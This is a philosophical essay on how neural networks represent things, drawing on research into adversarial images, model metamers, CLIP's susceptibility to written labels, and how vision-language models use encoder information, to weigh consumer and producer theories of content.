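People may be more like classifiers than the panda example suggests. Buckner describes an experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues altered images in a way that could mislead people who had little time to look. People often classified one altered picture of a cat as a dog. Facchin notes in *Troubles with mathematical contents* that people are not misled in normal conditions. Human vision may therefore respond to some of the same faint features at first and then give more weight to visible ones.

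Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images from several sources and asked them to choose the label a computer would probably give. People chose the computer's label much more often than chance would predict. This shows that people can recognise some of the resemblances that mislead a classifier, but not that those resemblances mislead people too. Many of the images were patterns that looked like nonsense, and people's success with those may not extend to changes nobody can see.

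Zhou and Firestone suggested that classifiers have not learned to distinguish looking like something from appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking that it might be one. If a classifier's output means only *this looks like a dog*, it may be accurate about the cloud. This defence works for the altered dog only if the picture looks like a cat in some respect. An undistracted viewer sees no such resemblance, though someone who only glimpsed the picture might.

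The experiment by Elsayed and colleagues also complicates the definition of an adversarial input. If an image's true class is whatever a person would say it is, the class may depend on how long the person looks. An unhurried viewer's judgement seems a better standard, because people are usually more accurate when they have more time.

### The same mistake with different numbers

Facchin uses adversarial inputs to argue against Frances Egan's view that computational systems represent only mathematical objects, such as the inputs and outputs of the functions they compute. On Egan's view, the toy classifier represents numbers, and describing its state as being about cats is a gloss that helps us understand what the calculation is for.

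Egan explains failures as mathematical mistakes. If someone reaching for a cup overshoots it, the motor system may have calculated too large a distance. Facchin points out that this explanation works because the size of the error in the calculation matches the size of the error in the movement. He finds no such match for adversarial inputs, because the same altered image can mislead two networks in the same way even though their weights, and so their calculations, differ. He adds that existing explanations of adversarial inputs, including those of Ilyas and colleagues and of Zhou and Firestone, refer to properties of things in the world as well as to numbers. He also argues that engineers knew what function their classifiers computed, yet adversarial inputs surprised them.

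The surprise is weak evidence, because one can know every rule of a calculation and still fail to foresee its results. The argument from different numbers is stronger, but Egan could use later work to answer it. In Stevinson and colleagues' experiments, attacks transferred more often as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Arora et al. add that if two models encode and read out features in ways that differ only by a rotation, the same changes will damage both most. A state with the values (1, 0) in one model might correspond to (0, 1) in the other, but the relations among the states would be the same. Egan could therefore explain the shared mistake by this common mathematical structure.

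Even so, the structure does not explain why the output counts as a mistake. When the toy classifier labels the altered dog "cat", its arithmetic is correct, because 1 − 2 is −1. If the state represents only that number, nothing has gone wrong. To call the output an error, we have to say that the state should indicate which animal is in the picture, and Egan treats that claim as part of the gloss. She could say that the mistake exists only relative to our purposes. A consumer theorist would say that the output is a mistake because it fails to perform its function, provided that training or use has given it one.

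## Different images that produce the same internal state

The toy classifier outputs "cat" for both the altered dog and an ordinary cat, but the dog's score is −1 and the cat's is −3. Treating both scores as the single state C ignores that difference. This does no harm if the shelter's website only checks whether a score is below zero, but another program might use the score itself, for example to send doubtful pictures to a staff member.

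### Same state, same output

If two images x and y produce the same internal state, so that h(x) = h(y), they must lead to the same decision, as long as nothing downstream has any other input. This holds in a fixed feedforward network, meaning one whose weights no longer change and whose signals only travel forwards. But many networks have skip connections, which carry signals past one or more layers, and a match in a layer that some signals bypass does not guarantee the same later effects.

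Whether two different states lead to the same output depends on the consumer. Suppose the state is a single number, 4 for one picture and 9 for another. A consumer that outputs "dog" for any number above 0 does so for both pictures, but one with a threshold of 6 does so only for the second.

If the system contains only the first consumer, 4 and 9 seem to have the same downstream role. But, as with the spoof detector, changing the threshold can give them different roles, for example if an engineer raises it to 6 at night. So whether they have the same role depends on which consumers we count and in which circumstances. We could try to avoid this choice by counting every consumer that anyone might attach, but then only exactly equal states would have the same role, because some threshold lies between any two different numbers. Sorting states by role would then give the same result as sorting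 them by pattern.

The states 4 and 9 can also have different effects during training. Suppose the consumer's score is w × s, where s is the state and w is a weight. A small change in w changes the score in proportion to s. If the score needs the same correction for both pictures, training changes w 2.25 times as much for 9 as for 4. Two states that lead to the same label now can therefore leave the network with different weights.

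Experimenters can rarely make two states exactly equal, so they also need to know how much a consumer's output can differ when the states are close. Suppose the consumer computes a score by multiplying each number in the state by a weight and adding the results. Its scores for states a and b differ by at most ‖w‖ × ‖a − b‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the states. A near match therefore limits the difference in score, but the labels can still differ if the scores fall on opposite sides of a threshold, as 5.99 and 6.01 do when the threshold is 6.

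### Matching the state of another picture

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) made pictures that look nothing alike produce nearly the same internal state. They took a source picture, such as a car, and a guide picture, such as a dog, and altered the source so that its state in a chosen layer came as close as possible to the guide's. They usually let each pixel value change by at most 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. The altered picture still looked like the car to people.

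Most of the tests used the last layer before the class scores in CaffeNet, an image classifier. On average, the alteration reduced the distance between the two pictures' states to 12 per cent of what it had been. In a test of 100 random pairs, CaffeNet gave the altered picture the guide's label 95 per cent of the time. The other 5 per cent got neither the guide's label nor the source's, so a near match did not always lead to the same output.

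Training may have little to do with this. When Sabour and colleagues gave CaffeNet random weights, the distance fell to 26 per cent, and with one special kind of random weights it fell to 12 per cent, as in the trained network. They suggest that the network's structure may be a significant factor. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) reports that even before deep networks became common, researchers had shown that small changes could give any two images nearly identical descriptions under SIFT, a hand-designed method for describing image features. Sabour and colleagues' technique was less reliable on hand-written digits, and it often failed at this layer on a network fine-tuned to classify photographic style.

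A consumer theorist would say that the altered car puts the trained network in a state that falsely represents a dog, because the remaining layers use that state as they would use one produced by a picture of a dog. A producer theorist may well agree. If an untrained network is just as easy to mislead, training probably did not select the response to the altered car, so the case is more like the bug b than the faint feature n. On a historical theory, the untrained network makes no mistake, because none of its states has a function yet.

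### Where the altered picture leaves its source

The network processes an adversarial image differently if it was altered only to change the label. Sabour and colleagues compared both kinds of altered image with their sources by counting active units, those with a value above zero. The table gives the number of units active for both images as a percentage of those active for either.

| CaffeNet layer | Altered only to change the label | Altered to match a guide |
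|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 94% | 78% |
| Third convolutional layer | 85% | 60% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 70% | 33% |
| Last layer before the class scores | 39% | 12% |

Both kinds of picture still resemble their source in the early layers but diverge from it in later ones. The images the researchers reconstructed from early-layer activity were closer to the source, while those from late-layer activity were closer to the guide. In almost all cases, the resemblance to the guide began at the layer the researchers had chosen to match.

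A picture altered only to change its label never ends up among the ordinary pictures of its new class in this way. Even in the last layer before the class scores, its state lies unusually far from its nearest neighbours, so it shares little with those pictures except the label. A detector for unusual states in that layer could catch many such pictures. It would be much less useful against matched pictures, whose states looked like ordinary members of the guide's neighbourhood in two statistical tests. Sabour and colleagues left open whether a detector could learn to recognise them.

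Detectors for AI-generated pictures give a reason to look at earlier layers. *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes classifiers built on CLIP, a network trained to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers. Each classifier used one layer of CLIP or a group of neighbouring layers. The classifiers typically distinguished generated pictures from real ones best when they used layers before the final one, and classifiers at different depths made mostly different mistakes. Adversarial inputs are different from generated pictures, so the result may not apply to them, but it shows that a late layer can lose, or at least obscure, differences that earlier layers preserve.

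It is misleading to say that a system "responds identically" to an adversarial image and an ordinary one without specifying which part of the system does. If someone altered the image only to change its label, the network gives both images the same label, but most of its internal states differ. If someone altered it to match the ordinary image's internal state at a particular layer, the states are roughly the same from that layer onwards. The whole network responds identically only when the pixels are the same, as with the video injected into the lock.

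### Model metamers

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same colour because they have the same effect on the eye. Vision scientists call such lights metamers. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created metamers for artificial networks. They started with random noise and adjusted it until its activations at one stage of a network nearly matched those for a natural photograph. Unlike Sabour and colleagues, they did not require the resulting image to resemble anything in particular.

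The researchers accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of random pairs of training images matched each other, and the network gave it the photograph's label. Correlations between the matched activations were typically close to 1. In networks with skip connections, they matched only stages where all the branches meet, so that the later stages would match too. Activations at earlier stages generally still differed.

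People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Twenty-two participants judged metamers from five standard image classifiers, and 21 judged metamers from five more classifiers trained on larger collections. The later the matched stage, the fewer metamers people recognised. For the latest stages they did little better than chance (about 6 per cent), and many of the images looked like noise. The networks classified the same images about as well as natural photographs.

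Feather and colleagues chose to ask people for a metamer's category rather than whether it looked the same as its photograph. To judge whether the two looked the same, a person could use any difference that any part of the visual system detects. Most of the networks had learned only one task, so asking for a category gave people a more comparable one. In effect, the researchers had to decide which of the brain processes that use visual information to count.

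A later experiment, reported in *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), did ask people whether images were the same. Participants accepted 29.4 per cent of scenes that a computer had generated from the places where someone had looked in the original, and 27.7 per cent of scenes generated from random places. "Same" judgements were more common when the pictures were more alike in the early, middle and late layers of a network used as a model of the visual system. This fits the idea that people draw on several levels of processing when they compare pictures.

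Late-stage metamers are hard to recognise partly for reasons peculiar to each network. Other networks generally failed to recognise those from a standard ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than natural images. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that late-stage metamers became recognisable when they matched four convolutional networks at once, but not when they matched four transformers, which have a different design. The researchers judged the results using other networks and measures of image quality, so the study supports Feather and colleagues' explanation but does not test it on people.

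Researchers can also search for images that produce a similar output from very different states. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) looked for images that kept the response of one output unit while moving an earlier state as far as possible. For 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet50, changing the pixels in this way reduced the unit's response by 34 per cent on average, so the match was only rough. Moving the pixel values mainly changed brightness and contrast, moving a middle layer's state changed texture, and moving a late layer's state changed the object's pose. A consumer that receives only the output does not get much of this information, even though the network computed it earlier.

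### Pairs that CLIP encodes almost alike

Ordinary, unaltered pictures can also produce roughly the same state. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues searched two large collections for pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost alike but DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels or captions, does not. They compared states by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They kept pairs that scored above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.

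They built a test from 150 such pairs, with 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7 per cent correctly. Models that combine an image encoder with a language model got credit for a pair only if they answered both questions correctly, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Of the models available around the end of 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than that. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which use CLIP's encoder, tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7.

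Two pictures whose CLIP states have a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart, so a downstream system might be able to distinguish them. Only an exact match would prove that CLIP had lost the difference. The language model may fail to tell the pictures apart because the difference is missing from CLIP's state, or because it is there in a form the language model does not use. Baker and colleagues separate these possibilities by distinguishing the information a state carries from whether its format is usable. For example, signals leaving the eye carry information about which object is present, but the brain has to process them further before a simple downstream system could extract it.

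"CLIP's state" can refer to more than one list of numbers. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) explains that one version of CLIP first produces 1,024 numbers for an image, then converts them to 768 that it can compare with a caption. The conversion multiplies the first list by a grid of weights and rescales the result to a standard length. Because the grid reduces 1,024 numbers to 768, at least 256 independent directions of change in the first list have no effect on the second. Two pictures could therefore have the same second list but different first lists. The paper's detector uses the first list because the conversion may discard details that help to identify generated images.

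Fine-tuning can reduce these blind spots. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports that it enabled CLIP to match more of these difficult pictures to the right captions. Making CLIP larger and training it on more data had helped with only two of the nine kinds of detail that Tong and colleagues identified.

### What counts as one state

Suppose a layer has three units, and a picture of a dog produces the state (6, 2, 0). A consumer outputs "dog" if the first number is greater than the third. The table compares three pictures of a car with the picture of the dog, using four criteria for when two states are the same.

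| Picture | State | Exact list | Region: within 1 of the dog's state | Direction: first number minus third above 0 | Set of active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car altered to match the dog | (5.8, 2.1, 0) | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| Car altered only to get the label "dog" | (4, 0, 3) | Different | Different | Same | Different |
| Ordinary car | (1, 0, 5) | Different | Different | Different | Different |

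Sorting by exact list or by region raises the same problem as the lock did, which is deciding how close is close enough. Sorting by direction groups together all the pictures labeled "dog". But sorting by active units puts the second car with the ordinary car, because both activate the first and third units, even though the consumer labels them differently.

Interpretability researchers often look for directions or similar features inside a state rather than treating the whole list of activations as the unit. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces how CLIP recognises a picture of a blue mobile phone. An early-layer feature responds to the uniform blue, a middle-layer one to the keypad, and a slightly later one to a device with buttons. On this approach, a blue phone and a black one could share the keypad state but differ in the colour state. The question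 of whether two pictures produce the same state would then have a separate answer for each feature.

Neuroscientists face a similar choice. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, discusses a region of the human brain that responds more strongly to faces than to other things. Its overall level of activity makes it look specialised for faces, but the pattern of activity across the region also distinguishes cats, scissors and chairs. So two objects could produce the same total activity but different patterns.

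In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) argues that the evidence does not justify a general belief that a network's units, sets of units or layers represent individual aspects of what the network models. Feature tracing offers some evidence against his view, but "keypad" is a researcher's description of what activates a feature, and the feature might respond to any grid of small shapes.

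The consumer can help us choose the unit of analysis. In the toy example, the label depends on the first number minus the third, so the direction corresponding to that difference is the right unit for explaining the label. If another consumer checked which of the network's units were active, the second car would produce a different state for that consumer. Relying on the consumer makes the choice less arbitrary, but it also makes the number of states depend on which consumers exist.

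### Comparing two different networks

For most pairs of networks, researchers cannot test whether two states are the same by checking for identical lists of numbers, because one network may produce 768 numbers and the other 1,024. They can instead compare how the states within each network relate to one another, as in representational similarity analysis. Poldrack points out that there is no single correct way to measure similarity between patterns of activity. Using the same measure for both networks makes the comparison consistent but does not settle which measure to use.

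Landau and Keren examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, an ambitious conclusion that Huh and colleagues drew from such comparisons in 2024. Huh and colleagues found that larger and more capable models are more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, even when some process images and others process text. They proposed that the models are converging because all of them increasingly approximate the structure of one underlying reality.

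Landau and Keren reply that similar activation geometry, meaning a similar arrangement of states, does not fix what those states represent. Suppose two networks both give a horse and a cow at night a similarity of 0.9, and both give a horse and a car a similarity of 0.1. Their geometries match perfectly, but they would match whether both networks mistook the cow for a horse or both correctly represented *horse or cow at night*. This is the disjunction problem, and finding the same tendency in a second network does not clarify what the first one represents.

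In mathematical work from 2026, Gröger and colleagues found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. After they corrected for this, many of the reported similarities between models disappeared, and those that remained were mostly local.

A defender of convergence can make the weaker claim, which Landau and Keren acknowledge, that different models learn a similar statistical model of whatever produces their data. This claim implies nothing about the nature of reality and does not require each state to have settled content. Poldrack gives a reason to expect some convergence of this kind. A grey-scale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible values, so no system could learn a separate response to every possible image. He therefore argues that any system that behaves intelligently must have internal states that reflect the structure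 of the world.

A bolder reply is that geometry narrows down content even if it does not fix it. If a network arranges its states for 100 animals much as the animals resemble one another, it would be strange to interpret those states as being about cars. Shea's theory allows content to come from such a correspondence, provided the system uses it to achieve its outcomes. This seems right, but it makes the network's use of the arrangement part of the explanation, which is what Landau and Keren wanted. It also does not settle the case of the horse and the cow at night, because they are neighbours on either interpretation.

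How much two networks agree also depends on which images we test. They may arrange ordinary photographs similarly and still disagree about one network's metamers. In Sabour and colleagues' experiments, 54 per cent of the pictures altered to mislead one network also misled others, but usually not into giving the guide's label. CLIP and DINOv2 disagree about unaltered pictures too. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) reports that DINOv2 separates categories well but does poorly on many of the attributes that people mention in captions.

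The lock and the photo album contain copies of the same encoder, so both respond to any given image with the same internal state. No two networks could converge more closely, yet a consumer theorist assigns their states different contents. A defender of convergence can accept this by claiming only that the states are of the same kind, and leaving something else to determine their content.

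## One image encoder read by several downstream systems

Engineers build real systems much like the invented lock and photo album, with different programs sharing an encoder. CLIP, the network that gives an image and its caption similar lists of numbers, is a common encoder. Some programs use its output to sort pictures, and others pass it to a language model that answers questions about them. Researchers have studied both kinds of program closely enough to compare what CLIP supplies with what each one uses.

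### An apple labelled "iPod"

To turn CLIP into a classifier, an engineer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod". CLIP's text encoder converts each caption into a list of numbers, and the classifier picks the caption whose list is most similar to the one the image encoder produces for the image. The classifier needs no training on labelled pictures.

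In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported that a classifier of this kind could recognise an apple, but called it an iPod when they stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on it. They also found single units in CLIP that responded both to a thing and to its written name. One responded to pictures of spiders, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

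One could say that this unit represents spiders and responds to the word by mistake, or that it represents *a spider or the word "spider"* and responds correctly to both. CLIP's training gives some support to the second reading. Training rewarded CLIP for matching images with their captions, and a picture with the word "iPod" visible in it is probably more likely than most to have a caption that mentions iPods. If so, responding to written words helped CLIP in training, much as the faint feature n helped the toy classifier to label dogs and cats. The encoder may therefore have made no mistake about the apple, judged by what training rewarded.

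### Switching off the parts that carry text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) located the parts of CLIP that let written words in an image mislead it. The versions of CLIP they studied cut an image into patches and keep a list of numbers for each patch, plus one summary list for the whole image. The classifier uses only the summary list. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information between lists.

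The researchers printed a wrong class name on each photograph in a large collection. At every layer, they trained two probes on the summary list, one to identify the object and one to identify the printed word. The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly in the first half of the network and then improved sharply. Its accuracy at the last layer was above 99 per cent in every version of CLIP they tested.

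To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 other photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the image went to the text. They then switched off heads one at a time, starting with the most text-focused, which removed each head's contribution to the summary list. A head stayed off if the classifier then got better at naming objects despite the misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary photographs was about to fall by a percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement.

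They switched off between 4.5 and 10.1 per cent of the heads, depending on the model. The table gives the results for ViT-L, a version of CLIP in which they switched off 29 of 288 heads.

| Test of ViT-L | All heads on | Text heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in ordinary photographs | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| Naming objects despite a wrong word printed on the photograph | 51.9% | 72.2% |
| Naming objects despite a wrong word on a Post-it note | 54.4% | 71.0% |
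| Recognising written words, given a short list of candidates | 65.8% | 35.5% |

Switching off the heads made the classifier much harder to mislead and barely changed its accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it nearly halved the model's accuracy at recognising words. The same heads therefore cause errors when a program uses the summary list to name objects, but help when a program uses it to read.

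When Hufe and colleagues added misleading words to one set of melanoma images, the accuracy of a version of CLIP adapted for diagnosing skin lesions fell from 84.1 to 62.1 per cent. Switching off the text heads raised it to 81.4 per cent. They also tried finding and blurring the text in each image before passing the image to CLIP. For ordinary objects, this worked slightly better than switching off heads, with 75.1 per cent accuracy for ViT-L, but it doesn't show which parts of CLIP carry the text.

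Their repair may not help every system that reads the encoder. Switching off the heads changes only the summary list, while many systems that connect CLIP to a language model also use the lists for individual patches. The researchers acknowledge that those lists still carry the written word, so the word might still mislead a language model after the repair has fixed the classifier.

### What a language model leaves unused

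A vision-language model is a system that answers questions about images. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a popular way to build one. Engineers take a language model already trained on text and connect it to a vision encoder through a small network, which converts the encoder's lists into input for the language model. They then train the combined system, usually on questions about images.

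Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested how much of the encoder's information such a language model uses. They examined four encoders, including CLIP, each connected to the language model Vicuna. The encoders' weights had stayed frozen while engineers trained the connection, so each encoder gave Vicuna the same output it would have produced on its own. The researchers compared Vicuna's answers with a direct readout, a fairly simple calculation on the encoder's output.

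In one task, the system receives two photographs of the same scene, taken from different viewpoints or in different light. One point is marked in the first photograph and four in the second, and the system has to choose which of the four matches the first. The direct readout compares the encoder's list for the patch at the first point with its lists for the patches at the other four and picks the most similar. The language model receives the same photographs and a multiple-choice question. The researchers also asked the language model each question with a blank image in place of the real ones. These are the results with CLIP as the encoder.

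| Task | Options | Direct readout | Language model | Language model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is nearer the camera | 2 | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Which picture matches the style of another | 2 | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Which point matches in another view of the scene | 4 | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Which picture shows a different object | 3 or 4 | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |
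| Which point marks the same part of a similar object | 4 | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Which point marks a part with the same function | 4 | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |

The direct readout did better on every task. When asked which object was nearer, the language model answered correctly about as often with a blank image as with the real one. The real image helped more with artistic style, though the model's accuracy there was still close to guessing.

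The comparison is not perfectly fair to the language model, because the researchers tell the readout where the marked points are, while the language model has to find them in the picture, read their letters and understand the question. For the question about nearness, they also trained the readout on another set of images. But Fu and colleagues tested several explanations of the gap. Adding trainable inputs to the question and tuning them on 1,000 examples brought only small gains. Direct readouts generally kept working on the lists as they passed through the translating network and the language model's own layers, so the information was not simply lost on the way in. On most tasks, further training the language model alone raised accuracy more than further training the encoder or the translating network alone.

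*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information about which parts of an image belong to which object builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model and then drops steeply. A language model can therefore refine what it receives from the encoder and still lose much of it before producing an answer.

Language models do use some of CLIP's output well. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied three systems built on CLIP and found that it gives the language model ready-to-use semantic information, roughly information about what things are. When they stopped CLIP from combining information across the image, the language model could largely make up for the loss.

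*VLMs Need Words* (2026) proposes that these systems do best when they can connect what they have to find with something nameable, which fits both findings. A language model might then easily find a cat's ear but do badly at matching an unnamed bump on a rock, even if the encoder's lists contain enough information for both. Results from *SOCO*, a benchmark that Dünkel (2026) describes, also suggest this. Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent system, scored 34.2 when it had to find an object part by matching it to one in another image, and 54.0 when the question described the part in words. The best score from an encoder alone was 81.0, but that encoder was DINOv2, so its lead over Qwen3-VL-8B may partly reflect a difference between encoders.

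### How probes and replacements can mislead

These studies use two kinds of test. A probe, or any other direct readout, shows that a state contains some information. To test whether a downstream system uses that information, researchers remove or replace part of the state and measure how the system's output changes. If s is the original state, s′ is the state with a part replaced, and g is the downstream system, the effect of the replacement is g(s′) − g(s).

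Suppose an encoder describes a picture with three numbers: a measures how much the object looks like an apple, t measures how clearly the word "iPod" appears, and d measures how near the object is. For a picture of an apple labelled "iPod", a = 1, t = 1 and d = 0.7. A classifier computes 3t − 2a and outputs "iPod" if the result is above zero. Here the result is 3 − 2 = 1, so it outputs "iPod". Another program, which ranks objects by nearness, outputs d.

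| Replacement | Effect on the classifier's score | Effect on the ranking program's output |
|---|---|---|
| Change a from 1 to 0 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 |
| Change t from 1 to 0 | −2 − 1 = −3 | 0 |
| Change d from 0.7 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5 |

Removing the written word lowers the classifier's score to −2, so it correctly outputs "apple". Changing the nearness does not affect the classifier. A probe could read all three numbers, so it would not show that the two programs use different parts of the state.

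We can also mistakenly credit the encoder with computation done by the probe. As Baker and colleagues point out, a powerful enough decoder can extract information from a format that simpler downstream systems could not use, just as somebody with the key can read an encrypted file. Researchers therefore tend to prefer linear probes, which only multiply the numbers by weights and add them up. But when a linear probe finds nothing, the information may still be there in another format.

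A probe that scores perfectly on its test may not have learned the intended feature. Hufe and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell photographs with added text from the originals, and it made no errors. But some of the originals already contained writing, such as watermarks, and the classifier labelled many of these as free of text. It had learned to detect the text the researchers added rather than writing in general. One attention head separated the two sets less well, and this seems to be partly because it also responded to the watermarks.

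Replacement tests can miss a part that matters if another part does the same job. If two heads each supplied a copy of t and the classifier used the larger copy, switching off either head alone would leave the score at 1. The test would show no effect for either head, although the classifier depends on the word.

Replacement can also create an effect that has little to do with normal operation. If a number is usually between 4 and 6, setting it to 0 gives the consumer a state that no real picture produces, and the output may change only for that reason. Copying in the value from another real picture reduces this risk. Changing the heads gradually can also help. Hufe and colleagues varied how much attention the text heads gave to the image and found that misleading words had more effect as that attention increased.

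Substituting blank images in the language-model study is the bluntest kind of replacement test, because it replaces everything the encoder supplies. For the question about nearness, the effect on accuracy was 61.8 − 62.3, or −0.5 percentage points. This suggests that the language model made little use of the picture, but many individual answers could have changed without affecting overall accuracy. If the real image corrected 20 answers in 100 and spoiled another 20, accuracy would be the same with or without it. Fu and colleagues also found that the language model chose each option about as often in both conditions, but this does not rule out such changes either.

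A more selective replacement supports the claim that language models fail to use information they have. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, 2026) reports a method that uses the language model's attention to highlight the parts of a picture that contain the evidence. The method raised accuracy in several families of models without further training.

Even a well-designed replacement test doesn't show what a state represents. Baker and colleagues note that a stroke might change how a frog catches prey, but not because of anything the damaged cells represented. Similarly, the effect of −3 shows that the classifier uses t, but not whether t represents a written word, a device, or a kind of caption.

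### Information, usability and use

Whether CLIP represents how near an object is depends on what we require of a representation. Baker and colleagues sort scientists' and philosophers' requirements into three levels. The table applies these levels to the systems with frozen encoders.

| Level | What it requires | Does CLIP's output represent nearness? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The state depends statistically on nearness | Yes |
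| Usable | The information suits some task and has a format that a plausible consumer could use | Yes, if the trained readout counts as plausible |
| Used | The state affects what happens downstream | Hardly, when the consumer is the language model |

At the level of information, the disjunction problem arises because CLIP's summary list for the labelled apple carries information about both the fruit and the word. At the usable level, a researcher will call the word's influence a mistake if they are interested in naming objects, but not if they are interested in reading.

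The argument for requiring use is that we usually mention a representation to explain what a system does, and information that has no effect on an answer cannot explain it, however easily a probe can read it. For example, knowing that CLIP's lists contain information about nearness does not help us understand why the language model chose the wrong object. For a similar reason, Landau and Keren recommend tracing how a model's parts act on one another before deciding what the model represents.

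Rosa Cao, who co-wrote the review with Baker, sets a stricter condition in her own work on signals in the brain. She argues that a signal has meaning only for a receiver that can gain something from the world by acting on it and has some flexibility in how it responds. A single neuron hardly meets these conditions, so she concludes that neurons have little or no access to meaning about the world outside the organism, and that the receiver has to be something more like the whole animal. By this standard, the next layer of a network like CLIP would not count as a consumer, because it always performs the same computation. A language model that can answer many questions about the same picture has more flexibility, though it is less clear what it gains by answering correctly.

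A drawback of requiring use is that it excludes states that will matter only later. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who has memorised a phrase in a foreign language by its sound. The memory does not help them understand or answer anyone until they learn what the phrase means, but it is odd to leave the memory out of an account of how they learned the language. The information about nearness in CLIP's output is in a similar position before anyone trains the language model to use it.

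Their scheme also distinguishes misusing a representation from ordinary misrepresentation. Someone wearing prism glasses may reach to the left of a cup because the glasses shift the image. The visual system still contains accurate information about where the cup is, but the person's movements do not yet take account of the shift. Similarly, a language model could choose the wrong object even though CLIP's lists would have supported the right answer, so a wrong answer need not mean that the encoder's state is false about nearness.

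### Whether a state has a different content for each consumer

Suppose an engineer connects the toy encoder to a text reader that outputs "iPod" when t is above 0.5. When the camera is pointed at the labelled apple, the text reader is right and the classifier is wrong. Papineau's formula explains this by giving t two contents. The text reader succeeds if the word "iPod" is in the picture, so for the text reader, t represents the word. The classifier succeeds if the object is an iPod, so for the classifier, a high t counts in favour of *this is an iPod*, which is false.

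Dividing the state more finely only partly avoids this. The ranking program uses d and the classifier uses a and t, so we could give each number a single content. This works for d but not for t, because the classifier and the reader both use t. The heads in CLIP seem to present the same difficulty, since switching them off affected both naming objects and reading words.

Someone who wants t to have a single content could say that it represents the word, whichever system reads it, and that the classifier draws a bad conclusion from a true premise. The producer theorist gives the same kind of answer about the lock. The answer is attractive here because we can identify the heads that respond to writing. It also makes the repair easy to understand, since switching off those heads removes the premise.

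But this answer depends on finding a separate number for the word. The unit that responded to spiders and to the word "spider" had already combined the two, so a program that uses only this unit cannot distinguish which of them caused its activity. The unit seems to represent an animal for a program that counts spiders in photographs, and it may represent a topic for a program that finds pages mentioning spiders. The producer theorist can still assign it one content, such as *something to do with spiders*, but that content is so vague that both programs' states would be true even when the first program counts a printed word as an animal.

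Baker and colleagues accept that a new user can change what a state represents. Their example is an authentication system that records the electrical activity of someone's brain and uses it as a signature. Inside the brain, the activity may represent something the person is thinking about, but for the authentication system it only identifies the person. They define the user as whatever process uses the state to perform the task in question, so there can be as many users as there are tasks.

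This makes it hard to say whether a language model counts as one downstream system or several. The same model can use the same lists from CLIP to answer which fruit is in the picture and then which word is on the label. It would be strange if the content of the lists changed whenever the question changed. To answer both questions correctly, the language model must at some point treat the fruit and the word differently. We could therefore look for the two contents in its own later states and say that CLIP's lists supply the evidence for both. The classifier has no such later states, because it only compares the summary list with a few captions.

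### Consumers need information

If every consumer gives a state another content, it is hard to see what would limit the number of contents. Suppose someone connects CLIP to a lamp that is supposed to light up when it is raining in Oslo, and points the camera at a bowl of fruit in Lima. Lighting up serves the lamp's purpose only if it is raining in Oslo. A theory on which functions can come from design and content depends only on the consumer's purpose therefore implies that CLIP's state represents rain in Oslo, which is implausible.

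Nicholas Shea's objection to purely consumer-based theories, which Millikan replied to in 2007, suggests a way to exclude such cases. Shea started from the idea that an animal often succeeds because it has a true representation. If a representation's content is by definition the condition under which the behaviour succeeds, this explanation reduces to the claim that the behaviour succeeded because the condition for its success was met. Shea therefore added a requirement on the input, so that a state represents a condition only if it also carries information about that condition. The explanation then also relates the success to a signal that tends to occur when the condition holds.

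CLIP's state for a bowl of fruit in Lima carries no information about the weather in Oslo, so on Shea's requirement it does not represent rain there, whatever the lamp is for. By the same requirement, if CLIP gave exactly the same output for a dog facing left and a dog facing right, no consumer could make that output represent which way the dog was facing. CLIP's near-identical pairs come close to this case.

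Under Shea's requirement, the labelled apple still counts as an error for the classifier, provided that the word "iPod" usually appears with the device. Suppose that 1,000 photographs in a million show an iPod, and that the word is legible in 400 of the million, of which 300 show the device. A legible "iPod" then raises the probability that a photograph shows an iPod from 0.1 to 75 per cent. So t carries information about iPods as well as about the word. The producer's information limits the possible contents of t, but either of these two could still be its content, depending on the consumer's purpose.

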